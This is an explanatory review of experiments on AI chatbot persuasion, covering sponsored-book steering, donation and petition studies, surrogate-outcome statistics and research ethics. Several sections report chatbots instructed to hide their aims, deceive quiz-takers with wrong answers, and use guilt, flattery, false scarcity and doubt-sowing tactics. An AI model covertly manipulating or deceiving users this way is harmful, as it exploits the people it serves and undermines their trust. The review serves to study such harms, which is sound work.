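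ChatGPT may also have strengthened people's existing inclinations, so that generous people gave more and reluctant people gave less, which would barely change the average. A few participants changed their plans substantially, including one who cut their planned gift by £96 after talking with ChatGPT.

### Chatbots that promote sponsored books

Shops and advertisers have an obvious reason to make chatbots promote particular products. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner and colleagues, 2024) used a chatbot that subtly steered shoppers towards one of two novels by Haruki Murakami. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used a more realistic shop, with a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles at an average price of $7.40.

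The Princeton researchers recruited 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States and asked each to choose one book to receive after the study. They randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so these were no better or worse on average than the others. Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The rest told a chatbot what they wanted, and it found five matching books at a time, one of them sponsored. The chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

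In the simplest chatbot condition, the sponsored book came first but kept its original description. In the others, the chatbot wrote its own descriptions and was told to push the sponsored book. In one of these conditions, it was also told to be subtle enough that nobody would notice. In another, participants were warned that the chatbot would promote some products, and the sponsored books were labeled.

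| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Kept the book instead of taking $1 | Reported noticing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 33.1% | 11.7% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 30.3% | 10.7% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 37.6% | 22.3% |
| Persuasion with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 38.7% | 39.9% |
| Persuasion with instructions to hide it | 40.7% | 38.2% | 14.6% |

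Choosing at random would have produced 20% in the first column. Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no significant difference, but instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the share by 34 percentage points. The five models did not differ significantly.

The persuading chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book and tied it to the reader's tastes. They gave the alternatives short, flat descriptions and added warnings about them. Readers chose the sponsored book most often when the chatbot had cast doubt on the alternatives. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not control which tactics the chatbot used with each reader.

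#### Did the choice have real consequences?

Participants did not pay for their books, so the experiment did not measure spending in the ordinary sense. But they believed they would receive the book they chose, which gave them a reason to choose one they wanted. The researchers discovered only after collecting the data that they could not deliver the e-books, so they paid participants the retail price in cash instead. This cannot have affected the choices, because nobody knew about it during the experiment.

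After choosing a book, each participant could swap it for $1. This second decision is a better test of how much they valued the book, because keeping it meant giving up a dollar. In every condition, more than 60% took the money, even though the average book in the catalogue cost over $7. In a pilot, the researchers offered $2, and almost everyone took it.

People who had talked with a persuading chatbot kept their books about as often as the others. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had produced genuine conviction, since people who had merely given in to pressure would have taken the cash more often. The evidence is compatible with that view, but it does not rule out a modest drop in how often people kept their books. The share who kept their book was 4.6 points higher with the persuading chatbot than with the search page, with an interval from −4.7 to 13.8. Most people in every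 group preferred a dollar to their book, so any conviction the chatbots created was usually worth less than a dollar.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again. Among people who had talked with the persuading chatbot, 26 of the roughly 150 who had kept their book now gave it up for the dollar, about one in six. Among those who had used the search page, 10 of about 130 did, or one in thirteen. Some of those 26 may have been reacting to the news that someone had tried to manipulate them rather than to any fault in the book. Still, this measure comes closer to outcome harm than a count of sponsored choices, because it records people reversing a decision once they know what influenced it. By this measure, most people did not regret their choice enough to take a dollar instead.

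#### Did people notice?

Only 22.3% of the people who talked with the openly persuading chatbot said they noticed bias in its recommendations. The real rate of detection was probably lower, because 11.7% of the people who used the search page also reported bias, and most of them could not say which books it favoured. People who noticed the persuading chatbot's bias identified the favoured books with an average accuracy of 80%. When the chatbot had instructions to hide its intentions, reports of bias fell to 14.6%, statistically indistinguishable from the rate for the search page.

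The figure for labelled books is harder to interpret. Most participants in that condition reported no bias, even though the researchers had warned them about promotion and put "Sponsored" next to the books. Some may have overlooked the labels, but others may have seen them and not considered open advertising a form of bias, so a "no" to the survey question does not prove that a participant was unaware of the promotion.

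More than half of the participants chose a sponsored book despite a clear warning, but this does not show that labels are useless. The share of sponsored choices was 5.7 points lower with labels, with an interval from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. The researchers also recruited the labelled group two weeks after the unlabelled one, so random assignment did not guarantee that the two groups were alike.

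### Why the results differ

The lottery experiment was much smaller than the other two, but its size cannot explain why it found no increase in giving. With a standard error of £2.89, it had about an 80% chance of detecting a change of £8. It would almost certainly have detected an increase as large as Claude's relative to the money available, which would have been more than £20. It had only about a 60% chance of detecting an increase proportional to the canvassers', about £6.40. Its power was too low to rule out small effects of advice, especially small reductions in giving.

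The difference in stakes is also an unlikely explanation, although no experiment has tested this directly. The £1 bonus was certain, whereas each pound promised from the £97 lottery prize cost almost nothing on average if there was only one prize. People in the lottery could therefore expect to lose less by giving more, so they had less reason to resist a suggestion to do so. They might still have guarded the prize more carefully than a £1 bonus if they thought about its size rather than their chance of winning it.

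Participants in the lottery knew they were talking with an AI, while those in the donation experiment did not know whether their partner was one. If people discount advice from machines, this could have weakened ChatGPT's influence. However, the book buyers knew they were dealing with an AI shopping assistant, and most of them still took the book it was promoting.

What the AI asked for probably matters more. People lose almost nothing by choosing one free book over another, particularly when all five fit the request, whereas a donation leaves them with less money. The persuading chatbots had a large effect on which book people chose but no detectable effect on whether they would give up a dollar for it. The donation experiment shows that an AI can also persuade people to part with money, at least up to £1. Its 21 points are a share of a sum of money, while the book study's 34 are a share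 of people, so the two figures do not show that selling books is easier than raising donations.

Differences in the AIs' instructions best fit these results. Claude and the shopping chatbots each had a target, and Claude raised donations while the chatbots sold sponsored books. ChatGPT had no target, and its users' gifts did not rise. Within the book experiment too, the chatbots' instructions covered which book people chose but not whether they kept it, and only the choice clearly changed.

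The book experiment also provides direct evidence, because it randomly assigned people to chatbots that used the same models and display but had different goals. The chatbot without a persuasive goal could not write its own descriptions, so some of the 34-point difference may come from the added text rather than the goal. However, neutral descriptions seem unlikely to have had the same effect, since they would have helped the other four books as well.

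Nobody has yet made the equivalent comparison with donations. The canvasser study had no group in which Claude discussed Save the Children without trying to raise money, and the lottery study had no group in which ChatGPT tried to increase the gift. A lottery experiment that used both kinds of instructions with the same model and charity would separate the effect of telling the model to seek larger donations from the effects of the stakes and the setting. It would need a few hundred people per group to measure the effect of ordinary advice to within about £4.

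## Does a change of opinion predict a change of behaviour?

Most evidence on AI persuasion consists of opinion ratings, which help to predict harm only if an AI that changes opinions also changes what people do. The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are the most direct test so far, because they measured opinions and behaviour in the same people and varied the AI's instructions. On average, the AI changed both, but the versions that changed opinions most were not noticeably better at getting people to sign. The comparison is too imprecise to show that the two effects are unrelated.

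### Effects on signatures, money, effort and opinions

The researchers ran the first experiment in September 2025 and the second in March 2026. They preregistered both, recording their plans before collecting the data. Each experiment covered eight causes, such as electoral reform, child poverty and the welfare of pigs. The 14,779 participants gave 17,950 responses, so some took part twice. In both experiments, the comparison group had the neutral chat.

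Participants in the second experiment were asked only for a signature and a decision about 25 pence of charity money. Those in the first received a bonus of between 50 pence and £4 and could donate any part of it to the organisation behind the petition. They could also click on the screen up to 100 times, earning the organisation 3 pence per click, and at the end they could redirect the money raised to GiveWell.

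| Outcome | Effect in the first experiment | Effect in the second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Directed charity money to the petition's sponsor | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 points | Not measured |
| Clicks, out of 100 | +2.3 | Not measured |
| Support for the petition, in standard deviations | +0.20 with facts about the issue, +0.07 with random instructions | +0.15 |

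The effect on clicking is the least certain, because it came partly from the child poverty petition and was no longer statistically significant without it. The extra donations were small, at 8 pence per person on average and 12 pence among people with a bonus of £2 or £4. The effects on signing were large. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed earlier randomised experiments and found that the AI's effects matched or exceeded many of those from face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, though results varied considerably between studies.

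In the second experiment, the AI's effect on signing the petition was more than twice its effect on support for it, when both are measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around their average. For a yes-or-no outcome such as signing, it cannot exceed 50 percentage points, so the 19.7-point effect on signing is at least 0.39 standard deviations. Someone who had measured only opinions would probably have underestimated how much the AI changed behaviour.

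### Comparing versions of the AI

Researchers often use opinion ratings to find out which AI model or instructions are most persuasive. The resulting ranking applies to behaviour only if the models and instructions that change opinions most also change behaviour most. The first petition experiment tested 15 versions of the AI, combining five models with three kinds of instructions. The model gave facts about the petition, gave facts about the organisation, or followed instructions picked at random from a pool of 200. The researchers estimated each version's effects on support for the petition and on signing it, then calculated the correlation (r) between the two effects across the 15 versions. An r of 1 would mean the two effects rose together in a straight line, and 0 would mean they had no linear relationship.

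The correlation was 0.05. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18. Neither differed significantly from zero, but with so few pairs, even a strong relationship could easily go undetected. Fisher's transformation gives an approximate 95% confidence interval in four steps:

1. Convert the correlation to z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), whose sampling error is close to a normal distribution.
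2. Calculate the standard error, 1 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of pairs.
3. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors.
4. Convert both limits back with r = (e²ᶻ − 1) / (e²ᶻ + 1).

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs (n) | 15 | 8 |
| Correlation (r) | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| z | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Standard error | 1 / √12 = 0.29 | 1 / √5 = 0.45 |
| 95% interval for z | −0.52 to 0.62 | −0.69 to 1.06 |
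| 95% interval for r | −0.47 to 0.55 | −0.60 to 0.79 |

The data are therefore compatible with either a fairly strong positive relationship or a negative one. Having thousands of participants does not resolve this uncertainty, because they make each pair more precise without adding pairs. The interval for the first experiment may be too narrow, since the formula treats the 15 versions as independent although each model appears three times. Hackenburg and colleagues accurately write in their abstract that they "observed no evidence of a correlation", but elsewhere they call the effects "uncorrelated", which the intervals are too wide to establish.

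### Noise and a narrow range of effects

Random error in the estimated effects usually pulls a correlation toward zero. About 430 people talked with each version in the first experiment, so chance would move a version's signing rate by roughly 2.2 points in either direction. Suppose the true effects on signing had a standard deviation of about 2 points across versions. Only 45% of the variance in the estimates would then be real, because 2² / (2² + 2.2²) = 0.45. Even if the true effects on opinion and signing were perfectly correlated, the estimates would have a correlation of only about √0.45 = 0.67, and error in the opinion effects would lower it further.

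The second experiment had about 1,000 people per strategy, so its estimates were more precise. A chi-squared test of whether the strategies differed in their effect on signing gave a statistic of 22.4, compared with about 7 expected by chance. This suggests that roughly two-thirds of the variation between strategies was real. Noise alone would weaken a strong correlation in these data but not hide it.

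Noise can also make changes in opinion and behaviour look more closely related than they are. The same people supplied both measurements, so a version that happened to get unusually receptive participants would score higher on both. The researchers adjusted for how much participants supported the petition beforehand, which removes some of this error but probably not all of it.

The narrow range of versions also affects the correlation. All of them were instructed to win a signature, and in the second experiment their effects on signing ran only from 16.2 to 23.7 points. A neutral chat has, by definition, no effect on either measure. Adding it as a ninth pair would raise the correlation sharply, because every strategy increased signing and the strategies on average increased support. So opinion ratings might distinguish a persuasive chatbot from one that is not trying to persuade, without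 showing which of two persuasive chatbots will win more signatures.

### Facts change opinions more than they win signatures

The evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things is stronger in the comparison of strategies than in the correlations. In the first experiment, instructions to use facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the random instructions. The effects on signing were nearly the same, at 12 and 13 percentage points.

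In the second experiment, the strategy based on facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at winning signatures, where its effect was 16.2 points. Most of the other strategies aimed more directly at action. In one, the AI helped people form an "if-then" plan for when and how they would sign (21.2 points). In another, it led them from shared values to stated intentions and then to a pledge (20.6 points). Others appealed to emotion, to the person's self-image as someone who acts on their values, or to the regret they might feel if they did nothing. An AI that could choose among all the strategies did best, at 23.7 points.

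Participants' reports fit this account. Versions of the AI that people said they learned more from also changed opinions more, with correlations of 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second. The correlations between reported learning and signing were −0.15 and −0.16. In the first experiment, the confidence intervals from Fisher's method are about 0.65 to 0.96 for opinions and −0.62 to 0.39 for signing. These intervals don't overlap, so learning seems more closely related to a change of opinion than to signing.

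People who heard facts about the issue were 16 points more likely to sign than people who had the neutral chat, so Hackenburg and colleagues' conclusion that information drives persuasion on attitudes "but not on behaviour" is too strong. Facts may also work better when they concern the action itself, as in the canvasser experiment, where Claude explained what a donation would achieve.

The similarities between the eight strategies may matter more than their differences. In every one, the AI spent several minutes on the petition and tried to get the person to sign. People in the neutral chat read about the same petition and had the same chance to sign, but nobody urged them to. Simply asking may account for much of the effect, but the experiment cannot show how much because every version of the AI that asked for a signature also used one of the strategies.

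### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

Political campaigners distinguish persuasion in the narrow sense of changing people's minds from mobilisation, which is getting people who already agree to act. The petition experiments suggest that the AI did both, but mostly with different people. The extra signatures came mainly from supporters, defined as participants who had rated their agreement above 5 on the seven-point scale before the conversation. Opinions changed mainly among the other participants.

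A change of opinion may not predict a change of behaviour. Suppose one chatbot gives facts to 100 sceptics and 100 supporters of a petition. The sceptics' average agreement rating rises from 2 to 4, but they still don't agree enough to sign. A second chatbot helps people plan when to sign. Nobody's rating changes, but 30 more supporters sign. A study that measured only opinions would favour the first chatbot, even though the second had more effect on behaviour.

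Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether the pattern arose because supporters' opinions were already near the top of the scale and had little room to rise, and concluded that it did not. But the analysis was exploratory, so the finding needs confirmation in an experiment designed to test it.

An AI that mobilises a supporter to sign is much less alarming than one that gets an opponent to sign, because the supporter is acting on a view she already held. The large effect on signing is therefore weak evidence that AI can make people act against their convictions. But some harmful decisions begin with an existing inclination. A man who already finds a risky investment attractive may need only a push to buy it, even if his opinion of it doesn't change.

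### The test that medicine applies to a stand-in

Medical researchers have long faced a similar problem. It can take many years to see whether a drug prolongs life, so they often measure a surrogate outcome, such as tumour size, which they expect to predict survival. Some of these predictions have been badly wrong. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* describes a trial that tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent deaths. The researchers randomly assigned 1,498 patients to a placebo or to one of two drugs that suppress such beats, and stopped the trial early because patients on the drugs died at 2.5 times the rate of those on the placebo.

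The statistician Ross Prentice set out formal criteria for surrogates in 1989. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists four:

- The treatment affects the final outcome.
- The treatment affects the surrogate.
- The final outcome depends on the surrogate.
- The surrogate fully accounts for the treatment's effect on the final outcome.

Few surrogates satisfy the last criterion completely, so researchers now often ask how well the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the final outcome across many trials. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) explains why a correlation between surrogate and outcome in individual patients is not enough. Its main example is breast cancer patients who receive drugs before surgery. Those with no remaining tumour at surgery have less than half the risk of relapse or death of other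 patients (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Yet across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, the effect on tumour clearance predicted only about 3% of the variation in the effect on relapse and death (R² = 0.03, with an interval from 0 to 0.25).

One reason is that a third factor can influence both outcomes. Patients with less aggressive cancers are more likely both to lose the tumour and to survive, whichever drug they take. A treatment can also affect survival without acting through the surrogate, for instance by causing dangerous side effects. And doctors may give more aggressive treatment to patients whose tumours remain, which reduces the difference in survival between the original drugs.

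Other surrogates predict their outcomes much better. In eight trials of drugs for one type of early breast cancer, the effect on survival without relapse predicted about 85% of the variation in the effect on overall survival. But a good surrogate can become less predictive when circumstances change. In advanced colorectal cancer, the effect on the time before the disease worsened once predicted 98% of the variation in the effect on survival. In a later analysis, covering a period when patients had more treatments available after their disease worsened, it predicted 46%.

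### Do opinion ratings pass the test?

People who support a petition are presumably more likely to sign it than people who oppose it, but a third factor could cause both the support and the signature. For example, someone who cares deeply about farm animals will rate a petition about pigs highly and may well sign it. This correlation does not show that a chatbot could get people to sign by raising their ratings.

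The second petition experiment strongly suggests that opinion ratings fail Prentice's fourth criterion. The eight strategies raised support for the petition by only 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. But every strategy raised signing by at least 16 percentage points, including those with no statistically significant effect on support. A seven-point scale can miss small changes of opinion, but changes that small seem unlikely to account for so many signatures.

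The correlations between versions do not support using opinion ratings as a surrogate for signatures either. In medicine, the burden of proof lies with whoever proposes the surrogate. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, report that the German agency that assesses medical treatments counts a surrogate as highly reliable only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the correlation is at least 0.85. In the petition experiments, the lower ends were −0.47 and −0.60. However, the data also cannot show that opinions and signatures are unrelated.

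The medical standard does not fit these experiments perfectly, because medical researchers compare treatments across separate trials, often with very different drugs, whereas the petition researchers compared similar chatbots within each experiment. Testing a wider range of chatbots, including some that only inform, might show a stronger relationship between changes in opinion and changes in behaviour.

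Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier studies from other fields, including a field test of ways to promote vaccination, as evidence that effects on attitudes do not always match effects on behaviour. Psychologists call the failure to act on one's intentions the intention-behaviour gap, and one of their methods for closing it is to have people form "if-then" plans.

The gap between opinion and behaviour matters for election studies, which usually measure how people intend to vote rather than how they vote. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports experiments in which participants chatted with an AI that promoted a candidate. About one in ten participants in Canada and Poland changed their voting intention, as did about one in 25 in the United States. David Rand, a senior author, cautioned that voting intentions are not the same as votes.

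Results from real petitions are another reason not to assume that persuasive writing changes behaviour. AGI's *L'IA allunga le petizioni online, ma non porta più firme* (2026) reports a Cornell University study of 1.5 million petitions on Change.org, which introduced an AI writing tool in 2023. The researchers expected the tool to help, because earlier work had found AI-assisted writing persuasive and credible. To measure its effect, they compared users in the United States, Britain and Canada with those in Australia, who got the tool 11 weeks later. Petitions became longer and more alike, but they were no more likely to reach ten signatures, and the share that received a comment within 30 days fell by about 5%.

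The Change.org tool helped people write petitions, whereas the chatbots in the petition experiments talked to each potential signer, so the result does not contradict those experiments. The Cornell researchers suggest that people who leave the writing to AI may be less motivated to share their petition. If so, better writing would do little good, because most people sign petitions sent by someone they trust.

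### Do small acts predict costlier ones?

Signatures and small donations measure behaviour directly, but they are themselves surrogates when researchers use them to predict acts with higher stakes. Weir and Taylor describe a three-level ranking of evidence for surrogates. From lowest to highest, the levels are a plausible mechanism, a correlation between the surrogate and the final outcome across individuals, and evidence from randomised trials that treatments which improve the surrogate also improve the final outcome. The petition experiments provide no such trial evidence for acts such as handing over one's savings or stopping medication. An AI that can persuade someone to sign a petition could plausibly also persuade them to do these things, but that is only the lowest level of evidence.

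Even for the mild acts in the petition experiments, a larger effect on one did not come with a larger effect on the other. In the first experiment, the AI raised signing by 12.8 points and the share of people who directed charity money to the sponsor by 11.3 points. In the second, the effect on signing rose to 19.7 points, but the effect on the charity decision fell to 6.1 points. The researchers also changed the strategies, some of the causes and the form of the charity decision between experiments, any of which could explain the difference. Still, assuming a constant ratio between the two effects would have overestimated the charity effect in the second experiment.

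The acts differ in what people give up as well as how much. Signing a petition takes a minute and reveals an email address, and directing charity money costs the participant nothing. Someone about to transfer her savings has more reason to hesitate, and a relative or her bank may intervene. This would resemble the problem in medicine when doctors change a patient's treatment after seeing the surrogate outcome, and estimates based on small acts would then exaggerate an AI's power over large ones.

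Small acts could also lead to larger ones. The strategy that moved people from shared values to a pledge relies on their wish to stay consistent with what they have already said. People who signed also agreed to receive emails from the campaign, which could then ask them for money or time. If signing led people to give either, it would matter more than the small effort it takes suggests.

Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the acts they measured asked fairly little of participants, and suggest studying vaccination, dieting and news consumption. To find out whether signatures predict such behaviour, researchers would need to measure both with many versions of an AI. By Fisher's formula, they would need 15 versions to meet the German standard if the observed correlation were 0.95, and 86 if it were 0.90.

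## Can an experiment detect harm if it may not cause any?

Suppose a chatbot persuades one participant to give 40 pence of her bonus to Save the Children and another to give 40 pence to a charity run by a fraudster. The researcher records 40 pence both times, although the first participant has paid for something she values and the second has been defrauded. Donation and petition experiments measure how much a chatbot influences people, but not whether that influence leaves them better or worse off.

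Let b be the change in someone's behaviour that the AI causes, and v the value to her of each unit of that change. The AI makes her better off by b × v, and it harms her if that product is negative. Donation experiments estimate the average b but not v.

Even knowing the average v would not be enough, because an AI may have the most influence over the people whom the change hurts most. For example, a chatbot might promote a risky fund to 100 people. Buying it would leave 90 of them £10 better off and the other 10, who will soon need their savings, £90 worse off, so the average effect of buying is zero. If the chatbot persuades 10 people at random, their gains and losses should roughly cancel out. If it persuades the 10 who will soon need their savings, they lose £900 in total. The treatment effect is 10 percentage points in both cases.

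### What research ethics rules out

Ethics committees in the United States work from the Belmont Report, a statement of principles that a government commission published in 1979, and committees elsewhere apply similar rules. These rules permit some harm. Under the Belmont principle of beneficence, researchers must keep risks low and justify any that remain by the expected benefits. A cancer patient may take a dangerous experimental drug because it might save her life, but a volunteer whom a chatbot talks out of her savings gains nothing that could justify the loss. In persuasion experiments, beneficence therefore rules out serious or lasting losses but allows the loss of a few pence.

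The principle of respect for persons requires informed consent, so researchers cannot test a manipulative chatbot on people without their agreement. Researchers who posted AI-written arguments on Reddit without telling its users drew heavy criticism. But full disclosure would ruin most of these experiments, because a volunteer who knows that the chatbot will try to sell her a bad investment is warier than a real victim would be.

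Researchers usually address this problem with limited deception. The Belmont Report allows them to withhold information if doing so is truly necessary for the study, if participants face no undisclosed risks that are more than minimal, and if there is a plan to debrief participants where appropriate. Under the second condition, a researcher may hide the chatbot's aim or expose informed volunteers to a substantial risk, but may not hide both the aim and the risk, as harmful manipulation in the real world usually does.

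In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) worked within these limits when they tested chatbots with concealed aims. They told participants on the consent form that they would explain some details only at the end. They also excluded scenarios involving self-harm, explicit threats or anything illegal, and acknowledge that they may therefore have underestimated how strong manipulation can be when more is at stake.

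Researchers who plant a false belief must correct it in a debriefing, so they cannot wait six months to see how it affects someone's finances. Under the Belmont principle of justice, they also should not select people for their "manipulability" unless the research problem calls for it. A study of lonely or confused people would need a special justification and extra safeguards, and most researchers recruit ordinary adults from paid survey sites instead. In the risky fund example, their samples may include few of the 10 people who would lose most.

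Researchers have tried several ways to learn about direction without breaking these rules.

### A quiz in which bad advice costs money

A researcher knows v for certain if she sets it herself, much as Vernon Smith did with his tokens. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz. A participant who was persuaded to switch from a right answer to a wrong one lost money, whatever her tastes or values.

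The first of their two experiments had 1,242 participants from Prolific. Of these, 354 acted as persuaders and 888 took a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. The questions covered trivia, illusions and forecasts. Software randomly assigned 180 quiz takers to work alone, 354 to chat with a human persuader and 354 to chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the software also randomly chose whether the persuader should argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned a bonus when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

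| Partner | Correct answers after truthful persuasion | Correct answers after deceptive persuasion | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.2% | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |

Compared with people working alone, truthful persuasion by Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points (standard error 2.0, 95% interval about 8 to 16), and deceptive persuasion lowered it by 15.1 points (standard error 2.6, 95% interval about 10 to 20). Human persuaders changed accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction.

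If every correct answer earned the same amount, Claude's deceptive advice cost quiz takers about 22% of what they would have earned without it (15.1 ÷ 70.2 = 0.22), while its truthful advice increased their earnings by about 17%. The losses from deceptive advice were real but small, and they came out of a bonus, so nobody finished with less money than they had at the start. Akbulut and colleagues protected participants in the same way in an experiment on investing, where people could risk only money from a bonus.

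The last column shows why the direction of persuasion matters. Persuasion barely changed the overall scores, because each quiz taker received both good and bad advice and the effects cancelled out. People often gave the answer the persuader wanted (67.5% of the time for Claude, 59.9% for humans), but that rate doesn't show whether the influence helped or hurt them. The harm appears only when the researchers separate the questions with good advice from those with bad advice. The cancelling also made the experiment easier to defend ethically, since the average participant lost little.

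Claude was better at correcting people than at misleading them when each effect is measured as a share of the largest possible change. People working alone got 29.8% of the questions wrong, so truthful advice could raise accuracy by at most 29.8 percentage points, and it achieved 41% of that. Deceptive advice could lower accuracy by as much as 70.2 points, and it achieved 22% of that. Claude's deception seems more powerful than its honesty in raw points because accuracy had more room to fall than to rise.

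People also became harder for Claude to mislead as the quiz went on. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, the share who followed it fell by 1.6 percentage points with each question, or about 14 points between the first question and the last. There was no significant decline when Claude argued for the right answer, or when human persuaders argued for either answer. In an exploratory analysis, Liu and colleagues found that the rate at which people followed Claude's advice dropped from 72.6% to 60.5% after they had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. These people may have learned that Claude was unreliable, but the researchers did not assign these experiences at random.

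The second experiment used DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories. Truthful persuasion raised accuracy from 75.3% to 83.6%, and deceptive persuasion lowered it by 17.5 points, to 57.8%. So the basic result does not depend on one model or one set of questions. The comparison with human persuaders is weaker here because the human figures come from the first experiment.

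The quiz may understate how well persuasion works in real fraud. The researchers had told participants that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful", and half of it was false, so people had a warning and a chance to catch the persuader lying, neither of which a competent fraudster would give them. The quiz may also overstate the effect, because few people care much about a trivia question, and someone who accepts a stranger's word on the length of a river might not accept it about her pension.

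### Decisions with a worse option

Most of the decisions people worry AI will influence have no official answer, but some options are still plainly worse than others. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour and colleagues (2025) had 233 people make financial and emotional decisions after talking with a neutral AI assistant, one with a hidden aim, or one with a hidden aim and a set of psychological strategies for achieving it. According to Shen and colleagues' summary, the assistants with hidden aims moved people toward the harmful options in both kinds of decision, and the one without explicit strategies was nearly as effective as the one with them.

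The decisions in this experiment were imagined scenarios, so participants who preferred the harmful option lost nothing real. No comparison group faced real stakes, so the experiment can't show whether this distorted the effect. Unlike the petition and donation experiments, it does give evidence about the direction of the effect, though only on what people say they prefer.

The sample was also small, with about 78 people per group if the three groups were equal. If roughly half of each group chose the harmful option, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 16 percentage points. An experiment of that size can detect a large effect of a hidden aim, but it can't show that psychological strategies add little to that effect.

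Another difficulty is that researchers have to decide which option is worse. This may be easy when the decision is about money. If two shops sell the same camera with the same service and one charges £50 more, the more expensive offer is worse in one respect and better in none. Economists call such an option dominated, and choosing it is a mistake whatever the customer's tastes. Emotional decisions seldom have dominated options, since a choice such as confronting a friend may be wise for one person and disastrous for another.

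Researchers could also use dominated options in an experiment with real stakes. They could let participants spend a bonus in a shop where a chatbot promotes a product that the same page also lists at a lower price. Each purchase at the higher price would cause a small, measurable loss, which the researchers could refund afterwards. But in their book experiment, Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, so a reader who took one was not necessarily worse off.

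### The same tactics with harmful and helpful aims

Shen and colleagues varied the direction of influence but kept the method the same. They recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific. Each participant picked an everyday question on a topic such as careers, money, health, privacy or relationships, and rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100. They then discussed the question with GPT-4o for 5 to 10 turns, knowing it was an AI, and rated the statement again.

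Four of the six versions of the chatbot had a hidden aim, and each aim came in a harmful and a prosocial form. For example, a chatbot with a commercial aim either steered the user toward spending and sponsored options or pointed out cheaper alternatives, and one with an emotional aim either tried to make the user dependent on it or encouraged her to seek support from other people. Half of these versions also received personal details about the user. The two remaining versions were neutral assistants, one with personal details and one without.

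The instructions for the harmful and prosocial versions were identical except for the aim. Both told the model to conceal its purpose and offered it the same tactics, including guilt, flattery, false scarcity and making users doubt their own perceptions. Both versions were therefore set up to cause process harm, and only the likely outcome differed.

| Aim | Shift toward the aim without personal details | Shift toward the aim with personal details |
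|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +9.7 points | +10.4 points |
| Prosocial | −2.8 points | −0.4 points |

The prosocial shifts were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gap between harmful and prosocial aims was 12.5 points without personal details and 10.7 with them, and both were significant. Personal details made little visible difference.

Shen and colleagues suggest that the prosocial conversations produced smaller shifts because people tended to agree with the prosocial statements already. If so, the difference doesn't show that AI is better at leading people astray than at helping them. Suppose a chatbot always moves people 15% of the remaining distance to full agreement. Someone who starts at 30 out of 100 rises by 10.5 points, and someone who starts at 85 rises by about 2. The first shift is nearly five times as large, even though the chatbot is equally persuasive in both conversations.

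Random error in the ratings would widen the gap further. Some people who give a very high rating have rated the statement higher than they usually would, and their second rating tends to be lower. Very low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. This would happen even if the AI had no influence. To correct for it, researchers could compare people who gave the same statement the same initial rating, some of whom then talked to a chatbot with a hidden aim and some to a neutral one.

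That comparison is more useful than the paper's overall one. Shen and colleagues report an average shift of 5.83 points for all the chatbots with hidden aims and 1.44 for the neutral ones, a significant difference. But the table's four averages for the chatbots with hidden aims have a mean of only 4.2. If the groups were about the same size, the difference would be 2.8 points instead of 4.4, just short of the usual threshold for significance. This discrepancy does not affect the contrast between harmful and prosocial aims.

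"Harmful" here also describes the chatbot's aim, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone was harmed. The chatbot may have improved a participant's opinion of a sponsored product that would suit her. Participants rated their own beliefs and had no money at stake. Shen and colleagues recommend that later studies add real choices, such as payments or donations. After revealing the hidden aim, they asked each participant whether it was morally wrong. Such answers could help classify aims without relying entirely on the researchers' judgement, though a person may find an aim objectionable and still be no worse off.

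### Deliberation as a standard of good influence

With political opinions, people disagree even about which aims are harmful, so researchers who label a shift toward higher taxes harmful or helpful are taking sides. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) avoids this by judging influence against a process that people of different politics might accept as fair.

The process is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random, representative sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, bring them together in small groups to discuss the issues, let them question competing experts, and survey them again. The change in average opinion indicates how the public's views might shift if people had the time and information to consider the issues properly. If conversations with an AI move opinions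 in the same direction, that is some reason to think its influence is benign, whereas a shift in the opposite direction should be investigated.

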